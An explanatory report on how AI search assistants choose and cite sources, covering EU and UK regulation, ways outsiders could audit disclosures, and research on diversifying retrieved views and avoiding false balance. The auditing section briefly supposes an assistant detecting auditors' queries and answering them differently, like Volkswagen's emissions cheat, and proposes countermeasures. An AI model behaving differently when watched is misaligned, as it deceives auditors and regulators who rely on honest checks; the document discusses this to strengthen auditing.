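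ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search, and that the Commission's decision doesn't appear to separate search from chat. They conclude that the search function clearly falls under the new duties, and that it remains open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

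The rules may cover the chat function indirectly, since Article 34 covers a service's "related systems" and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting the chat function as one. Otherwise, the rules would cover a voting recommendation that ChatGPT based on a search but might not cover the same recommendation if it came from training alone. In Japan, turning search off made little difference to some models' recommendations, so rules limited to the search function could miss much of the problem.

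The result also depends on whether a company builds its assistant into another service. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* cites a Commission source who said that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct users to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for an assistant built into a social network, as Grok is. Two assistants that choose sources in the same way could therefore have different duties.

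The new duties do not apply yet. The European Commission gave the designated services four months to comply, "i.e. by January 2027". Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) also gives January 2027, while Rijo gives the end of December 2026. The dates may differ by only a day, since four months from August 31 is December 31.

Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI's risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, because the DSA names media pluralism and elections among the interests at risk. The first services the Commission designated, in April 2023, did not publish their risk assessments and audits until November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's would appear around March 2028, and the version of ChatGPT they describe might no longer be in use by then.

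Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does not require companies to disclose how their assistants choose sources. It requires them to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

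### Paid placement and ranking in Britain and the United States

The law treats payment more consistently than any other part of selection. EU consumer law requires traders who show search results to clearly disclose advertisements and payments made to rank products higher. British consumer law bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content. If a hotel paid for an assistant to recommend it in the body of an answer, either rule would be a natural starting point for a complaint.

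Britain also kept its own version of the P2B Regulation when it left the EU, so a repeal in Brussels wouldn't remove Article 5 from British law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, gained further power over Google in October 2025 by giving it "strategic market status" in general search. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to demonstrate that it ranks results fairly, including in those two features. This would go further than Article 5, because Google would have to supply evidence as well as a description.

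No general US federal law requires search engines to state their ranking criteria. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its power to act against deceptive practices. Its staff told search companies in 2002 and 2013 to distinguish paid results clearly from other results. In the 2013 letter, they extended this to any future form of search and noted that spoken results would need a spoken disclosure. The letters interpret the general ban on deceptive practices and do not set detailed rules for chatbots, but their reasoning fits paid recommendations in AI answers.

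A broader American disclosure law would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In 2014 a federal court in New York dismissed a lawsuit by democracy activists who accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of keeping their writing out of its results. The court held that the First Amendment protects a search engine's editorial choices about political content, even when the company leaves out views it dislikes. The case did not address whether a company can be required to disclose how it chooses results. A rule requiring disclosure only of payments would be easier to defend than one requiring a company to explain its political judgement.

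### How outsiders could check a disclosure

Disclosures are more useful when people would discover a false one. The table gives four invented statements and the evidence that would refute each.

| Company's statement | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| "We never cite the sites on this list" | One answer that cites a listed site |
| "Payments don't affect ranking" | Rankings that change when testers swap the names of paying and non-paying sites |
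| "Our instructions favour no candidate" | A line in the full instructions that does |
| "We prefer authoritative sources" | None, unless the company defines "authoritative" |

Repeated queries are the cheapest test, and they need no permission. Assistants vary from one run to the next, so a single missing citation proves nothing. Suppose a newspaper normally appears in 5% of an assistant's answers on a subject. If each answer is independent, the probability that it never appears in *n* answers is

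$$P(\text{no citation})=0.95^{n}$$

If a newspaper would normally appear in 5% of answers, the chance that it appears in none of 20 is about 36%, so its absence could easily be luck. With 60 answers the chance is under 5%, so luck is unlikely. The test would still not show whether the company excluded the newspaper or the newspaper blocked the company's crawler, as the BBC does. The tester would also have to estimate the newspaper's normal rate from other data, such as earlier answers or a comparable newspaper.

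Changing one attribute at a time gives better evidence of causes. A tester could give a model the same ten passages twice, swapping the names of a licensed newspaper and an unlicensed one the second time, and see whether its citations follow the name or the text. Ashkinaze and colleagues used this approach when they assigned figures to news sites at random. Outsiders can do this with the model but seldom with the search system, because they can't edit the pages in its index. They could publish pairs of test pages, but these would lack the history and incoming links of real sites and would clutter the web. The company can run the experiment properly by swapping names or payment records in a private copy of its index.

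Logs are the only way to check much of the rest. A useful log would include the queries the assistant wrote, the candidates and their order, the passages the model received and the pages it cited. An auditor could then see, for example, whether a paid partner moved up the ranking between two steps. The logs would have to be complete, and those Strauss and colleagues examined apparently were not. Real users' logs also contain private questions, but auditors could avoid using them by sending their own questions to the assistant.

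An assistant could detect auditors' queries and answer them differently, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and lowered their emissions during them. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and copying the wording of real questions. They can also compare the results with anonymised statistics from normal use.

Independent auditors can go further because they have access to the company's systems. The DSA forbids auditors' fees to depend on the result, but the company being audited still chooses and pays them. The larger problem is that vague disclosure produces weak audits, even from an honest auditor. An auditor can confirm that OpenAI excludes the sites on a published list, but if OpenAI states only that it values reliability, the auditor can confirm little more than that some measure of reliability exists.

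Under Article 40, regulators can approve outside researchers to request a company's internal data for studying risks to society. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research group, is already using the procedure for approved researchers to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. The same procedure will open for ChatGPT in January. Researchers could then request the lists of candidate sources they need to tell whether a political lean in the citations comes from the search results or the model.

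### Nutrition labels for AI answers

IPPR calls AI in its present form an "opaque and at times unreliable interface for news". The think tank has proposed standard "nutrition labels" for AI-generated news answers, showing what went into them, such as peer-reviewed studies and articles from professional news organisations. Such a label has advantages over a list of links because readers could take it in without clicking, and could compare assistants if every company used the same categories.

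The comparison with food makes the proposal look easier than it is. A laboratory can measure the sugar in a biscuit, but people disagree about which category a source belongs in. A label that counted *Shimbun Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, only as news would hide its party affiliation, which voters need to know. The standard would need published categories, someone to assign sites to them and a way for publishers to appeal.

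Counting sources is also difficult. An answer might cite five newspapers and one campaign website but take most of its content from the campaign, so a label based on citations would show mostly news. A label could instead be based on how much of the answer came from each page. Methods for measuring this exist, but their results depend heavily on how researchers score the match between the answer and the page.

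The label's main weakness is that it describes only what is in the answer. If an assistant cites three trials that favour a supplement and leaves out seven that don't, the label would truthfully read "three peer-reviewed studies". Since people trust answers more when they see links, such a label could make the omission more harmful. Adding the number of trials the search found, as in "ten trials found, three cited", would at least prompt readers to ask about the other seven. Stating the direction of those seven results would be better still. An assistant could produce the counts from its own logs, so an auditor could check them.

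### Flagging hidden ties between a source and its subject

A narrower proposal concerns sources with a stake in the question. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, give the example of an answer that recommends a product on the strength of a review by somebody the seller pays. The citation may support every word, but a reader will take the review for an independent opinion. The paper sets out four yes-or-no questions for each source in an answer and combines them in a formula:

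$$R=I\times A\times M\times(1-D)$$

An answer contains a material omission (*R* = 1) only if the source has a relationship with the subject (*I* = 1), the answer adopts the source's claim (*A* = 1), the relationship affects how a reader should interpret the claim (*M* = 1), and the answer does not disclose the relationship (*D* = 0). An answer that uses a manufacturer's list of a product's dimensions would normally not have a material omission, because it can make the list's origin clear and the relationship hardly affects what the numbers mean.

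Any of the four answers can also be unknown, which makes the result "unresolved". Each question has three possible values, so there are 3⁴, or 81, combinations, of which one is an omission, 15 are not and 65 are unresolved. The rule is stricter than logic requires. If a source has no relationship with the subject, *R* must be 0 whatever the other answers are. A checker that used this shortcut, and the similar ones for the other questions, would resolve 66 combinations instead of 16. Zhou and colleagues prefer the strict rule because it stops auditors from treating missing evidence as a sign of independence, but it would leave many harmless cases unresolved.

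So far the proposal is only a specification. The researchers' software handled all 81 combinations correctly and rejected 192 deliberately faulty records, but the researchers wrote the records themselves. They have not tested whether people or models can answer the four questions reliably about real web pages, or whether users benefit. *M* will probably cause the most disagreement because two careful auditors could differ on whether an old sponsorship still matters.

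Such a flag could work for the partisan sites described earlier. Reporters have identified the political publisher behind *The Alaska Independent*. If an assistant repeats the site's claims about the Senate race without naming that publisher, an auditor could reasonably answer all four questions and record an omission. The assistant could fix this by adding half a sentence that names the publisher, without dropping the source.

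The *Kalamazoo Beacon* is a harder case because NPR couldn't find out who ran it. Zhou and colleagues would not accept the tone of its stories as proof of a relationship, so *I* would remain unknown and the case unresolved. Publishers who hide their ownership well would avoid a finding that more open publishers receive. An assistant could reduce that advantage by telling users that a site doesn't name its owner, which anyone can check.

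## Making the selection more varied

Disclosure leaves users to correct for a one-sided answer themselves, and many don't. A company can instead make its assistant look for more varied pages and report more of what they contain. But some of the added pages will be less relevant, and an answer that gives every claim equal space can mislead as badly as one that leaves claims out.

### Penalising pages that repeat each other

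The best-known method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998. A search system using MMR picks pages one at a time. Before each pick, it gives every remaining page *d* the score

$$\lambda\,\text{Sim}(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\text{Sim}(d,s)$$

where *q* is the query, *S* is the set of pages it has already picked, and Sim is a measure of similarity, often cosine similarity. The first term rewards relevance to the query. The second is a penalty for resembling a page already in the set. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them, and at 1 only relevance counts.

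Suppose the system has picked page A, a shop's guide to a sleep supplement. Page B is another shop's guide, with a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity to A of 0.95. Page C reports a clinical trial, with a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity to A of 0.2.

| λ | Score of B | Score of C | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.425 − 0.475 = −0.05 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | C |
| 0.9 | 0.765 − 0.095 = 0.67 | 0.54 − 0.02 = 0.52 | B |

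The two pages tie at λ = 0.75. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports the same value for an automated fact-checker whose developers wanted to favour relevance over variety. The value of λ, which users never see, can therefore determine whether the model reads about the trial.

Too strong a penalty makes answers worse. In *Finding the Right Balance*, Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) tested MMR on factual questions that each require two articles. A model that read the five most relevant passages gave the exact answer 50.8% of the time. With MMR, this fell to 50.3% at λ = 0.9 and 41.6% at λ = 0.5. One question needed an article on the 1925 Birthday Honours and another on George V. Ordinary ranking returned honours lists from five different years. MMR replaced the repeats with articles on Edward VII and George Champagne, but still missed George V.

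MMR was much more useful when the candidates included many near-copies. The researchers added copies of articles with the sentences reordered. Half were copies of articles needed to answer the question. With the most copies added, the five most relevant passages included 53% of the needed articles, compared with 75% for MMR at its best setting. Real search results can also be repetitive, for example when many newspapers print the same agency report. Brouillette and colleagues recommend using MMR only when the top results contain fewer distinct documents than the question requires. This works if the question clearly has two parts, but nobody knows in advance how many views the answer to a political question should include.

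### Different wording and different views

Pages can differ in wording, publisher and argument and still all take the same side. Five articles in favour of a carbon tax might discuss flooding, public revenue, air pollution, energy security and jobs, and MMR would treat them as a varied set. MMR can also discard a page that takes the opposing side because its wording is too similar to that of a page already selected. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* that two documents with opposing views may use nearly the same words. "The supplement helps people sleep" and "the supplement does not help people sleep" are an example.

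Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, tested search systems on about 3,200 questions from debate websites and opinion surveys, most with one view for and one against. Even the best system put every view in its top five passages for only about 40% of the questions. Yet the views were usually available on the web. When the researchers pooled the top 100 passages that four systems had found in a large snapshot of the web, the pool included every view for 89% of the questions.

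MMR increased the share of questions whose results included every view in four of eight combinations of search system and document collection, but it brought in more irrelevant passages in all eight. Searching separately for each view worked somewhat better. GPT-4 listed possible views, and the system searched for each one and filled the five places by taking the top passages from each search in turn. This increased the share in six of the eight combinations, though often only slightly. For one of the stronger systems, it rose from 30.6% to 33.7%.

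Separate searches probably help because search systems tend to return passages that agree with the query. In Chen and Choi's tests, the query "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" returned more passages that agreed with that statement than the opposite query did. An assistant that searches for both statements can use this tendency to find both sides. But the model must first list the views, and any view it leaves out will get no search of its own.

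### Reserving places for each side

A search system can also sort passages by the side they take and reserve places for each side. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, using 210 questions without a widely accepted answer. They skewed a document collection by adding factual passages that all took one side, then gave Claude Opus 4.8 five passages per question. When places were reserved, two passages supported the proposal, two opposed it and one was neutral. Another model scored each answer +1 for supporting the proposal, −1 for opposing it and 0 for being neutral. The table gives the average scores.

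| How the system chose five passages | Extra supporting passages | Extra opposing passages |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Most relevant, with a prompt to weigh both sides | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| MMR | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Quota | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Quota, with the same prompt | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The quota clearly beat MMR when the extra passages opposed the proposal, but the small difference when they supported it could be due to chance. MMR's answers leaned further than the quota's even though it picked slightly fewer of the added passages. The prompt alone did little, since a model can't report arguments from passages it never received.

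An average near zero doesn't show that each answer was balanced. If half the answers had argued for the proposal and half against, the average would also have been zero. The quota also depends on software sorting the passages correctly. For 23% to 30% of the questions, the software put at least one of the five passages on the wrong side.

Sorting by tone instead of by side would cause other mistakes. Daffara and colleagues note that a negative text can still favour a proposal, as an angry article about gun deaths might favour gun control. Making a selection more varied in one respect can also make it less varied in another. Agrawal and colleagues, who work at Amazon, used a language model to tag posts on a forum for sellers with their topic, sentiment and other details before indexing them. The sentiment of the retrieved posts then matched the whole forum more closely, but the posts came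 from a narrower range of businesses, covering 68% of the revenue bands on average, down from 78%.

### Asking the model for a range of views

A model that reads varied pages may still write much the same answer each time. In *DIVERGE*, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) had four models answer each of 200 open-ended questions ten times. Retrieving more varied pages hardly made the answers more varied. Prompting for a list of different answers did make them more varied, but often reduced their quality substantially.

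DIVERGE also presents a system of the same name, which has the model identify a view that its previous answers missed, search for pages on that view and write a new answer from them. This roughly doubled the variety compared with asking the same model repeatedly without search, while quality scores assigned by another model fell by less than 2%. The gain is less useful than it sounds because most people read one answer, not ten. Of the 30 poor answers the researchers examined, 40% had strayed from what the user wanted. The researchers also warn that looking for variety in medical or financial advice could expose people to inaccurate information.

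Developers can also train a model to give several views without being asked. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded a model for matching views on a reference list and gave a smaller reward for keeping the views distinct. When they left out the second reward, the model made its answers longer and longer to match more of the list.

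The training raised the coverage score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 21.0 to 47.2 out of 100. Prompting the untrained model to give several views raised it only to 27.3, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the same kind of prompt. However, a language model had generated the reference views, and the small model may partly have learned to write in their style. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, whose views came from surveyed Americans, the trained model scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 (0.428 against 0.441) but still much higher than the untrained model with a prompt (0.337).

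Broader answers don't have to be longer or less accurate. Yang and colleagues limited all answers to three to five sentences. When they used the quota and prompt on a collection without the added passages, an automated judge's rating for coverage of arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while its rating for accuracy hardly changed (4.79 and 4.76). Two people who compared 50 pairs of answers also rated the broader ones higher.

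People may like such answers, at least when they want to know what others think. Five people compared 48 pairs of answers about the seller forum and preferred the ones based on Agrawal and colleagues' tagged posts 79.2% of the time. In a much larger study, described earlier, Americans approved of short two-sided political answers almost as much as of answers that simply agreed with them. A company that added opposing views therefore probably wouldn't lose many users if the answers stayed short.

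Extra views are unhelpful when the user has asked for only one. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, asked ten models for a particular kind of explanation, such as the economic causes of Rome's fall. On the simplest questions, only 31% to 53% of the explanations in the models' answers were of the requested kind. A student writing an essay on Roman currency would have to separate the economic explanations from others, such as the barbarian invasions.

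### Unused sources, paired answers and source lists

An interface could show the best page that contradicts the assistant's answer, with a one-line summary of what the page found, since so few people open links. This would be more useful than listing every page the assistant found but didn't use, because most would be irrelevant or repetitive and would make the few that matter hard to find. Showing opposing evidence may still not be enough, since one-sided summaries changed people's attitudes even when balanced search results were on the same page.

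Two answers side by side would make some omissions easier to notice, as they did for the crowd workers described earlier, but would take twice as long to read. Two answers from the same assistant may also omit the same information, and a pair of opposing answers suggests that a question has exactly two sides of similar strength.

Letting users choose their own list of sources gives them the most control. Someone could exclude sellers from medical answers, or add a local newspaper that the assistant usually leaves out. NewsGuard's chatbot is a ready-made version. But people may choose sources they agree with, as chatbot users tended to do with single articles in the experiment described earlier. People who set up a list in advance, without a particular argument in mind, might choose a more balanced mix.

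A source list also controls less of the answer than users might assume. When Kim and Kim gave their models documents that contained only the requested kind of explanation, the models still added other kinds from their training. On the simplest questions, 36% to 50% of the explanations were of the requested kind, hardly better than without the documents. Someone who limits an assistant to three newspapers may read claims that came from none of them. Excluding certain kinds of source, such as sellers or campaigns, has the same weakness but is less likely to shut out views the user dislikes.

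### Licences, public assistants and competition

Assistants can only select from pages they can reach. In collective licensing, one organisation sells access to many publishers' work and divides the income among them, much as music societies do for songs on the radio. A small newspaper can rarely negotiate its own deal with an AI company. A collective licence open to every AI company on the same terms would let the newspaper sell access to its work and weaken the suspicion that an assistant favours its owner's business partners.

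A licence guarantees access but doesn't guarantee citations, so a system that ranks famous outlets higher would continue to do so. Paying publishers for each citation would encourage them to write for assistants, while paying every member of the organisation equally would reward people for setting up empty sites. Some publishers would still refuse, as the BBC has.

Licensing could also affect how much news there is to select from. IPPR warns that AI is beginning to erode the financial incentives to produce news. A ranking method cannot retrieve an account of a council meeting that no reporter attended.

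A public-service assistant, publicly funded and independent of the government, would have no advertisers to please. It could publish its ranking rules and spend money on languages that commercial assistants serve badly. But it could become a government mouthpiece in a country where the state controls the broadcasters. Even one free of state control might mainly cite its own journalism, and it would do little for people who never used it.

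Competition between assistants lets users ask for a second opinion. Several assistants together cover more viewpoints than one, but they can share gaps and biases, as OvertonBench and the Japanese voting advice showed. Companies also compete on what users notice, and neither the quality nor the political leaning of news sources seems to affect which answer users prefer. A company might therefore gain no users by improving its sources, but could gain many by flattering a political camp.

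### When equal space misleads

The main objection to all this variety is false balance, the impression that two sides are equally well supported when they aren't. Suppose eighteen independent studies contradict a claim and two support it, and each changes the odds by a factor of two, as in the earlier ten-item example. The odds against the claim are then

$$2^{18-2}=2^{16}=65{,}536\text{ to }1$$

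An assistant with a quota would show two studies for a claim and two against it, and a reader who assumed they were representative would think the claim had a 50% chance of being true. For years, news reports on climate change misled people in a similar way by pairing a climate scientist with a sceptic. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that impartiality did not require them to include people who deny climate change.

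Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only questions without an accepted answer. A real assistant also gets questions that have one, such as whether vaccines cause autism, and applying the same quota to them would do harm.

A common reply is to weight views by the evidence on factual questions and to give the range of reasonable views on questions of value. Agrawal and colleagues explain the difference in terms of uncertainty. Gathering more evidence narrows the possible values of the US corporate tax rate to one number, but it shows that small business owners hold a range of opinions on tax policy, and an answer should preserve that range.

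The second example is closer to a factual question than it looks. If a good survey found that 60% of owners dislike the policy, an answer that gave supporters and opponents equal space would misrepresent the owners. Answers about what people think should therefore present views in proportion to how common they are. Only a value question such as "Is the policy fair?" needs a wide range of arguments, because no survey can settle it and a rare argument may be the best one.

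Weighting by evidence is the right aim for factual questions, but assistants are poorly equipped for it. Counting pages favors claims that are repeated often, some of the best studies may be inaccessible to them, and models barely take a source's reliability into account. Where experts have reviewed the evidence, an assistant can rely on their review. Otherwise, it should at least say how many independent studies it found and how strong they are.

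The minority is also sometimes right. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and few believed the two Australian researchers who suspected a bacterium. An answer weighted by the evidence of the time would have given the bacterium perhaps one sentence, which would have been fair and would have let a curious reader follow it up. An assistant should give a poorly supported claim less space and explain why most experts reject it, rather than omit it.

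The range of views in an answer also needs limits, because almost any view has some supporters. A rule that an answer must include every view held by at least 5% of the public would be easy to apply, but on a question about cochlear implants it could leave out the objections of deaf people, who make up far less than 5% of the public. Requiring every "reasonable" view instead avoids a fixed cut-off, but whoever applies the rule must then decide which views are reasonable.

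Many disputes mix facts and values. The dispute over fluoride in tap water, for example, involves factual questions about whether it reduces tooth decay and at what dose it does harm, and a value question about whether a council may treat everybody's water without their consent. An assistant can answer the two parts separately, presenting the evidence in proportion on the factual questions and the main arguments on the value question. A rough test for a value question is whether two people who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about it.

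AI companies currently decide whether a question is a matter of fact or opinion, through the training and instructions they give their assistants. A supplement seller gains if an assistant treats the effectiveness of a failed product as a matter of opinion, and a government gains if an assistant treats the merits of a contested policy as fact. Leaving the choice to users wouldn't help much, because people who reject the evidence would call the question a matter of opinion. Expert panels could decide medical questions, but they have no special authority over what is fair.

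Companies could publish how their assistants treat the most disputed questions, and why, so that people can object. Assistants can also separate evidence from judgement in their answers. An answer about water fluoridation, for example, could read, "Most trials found less tooth decay. Whether that justifies treating everyone's water is a judgement." Readers can then see where the assistant drew the line and dispute it if they disagree.
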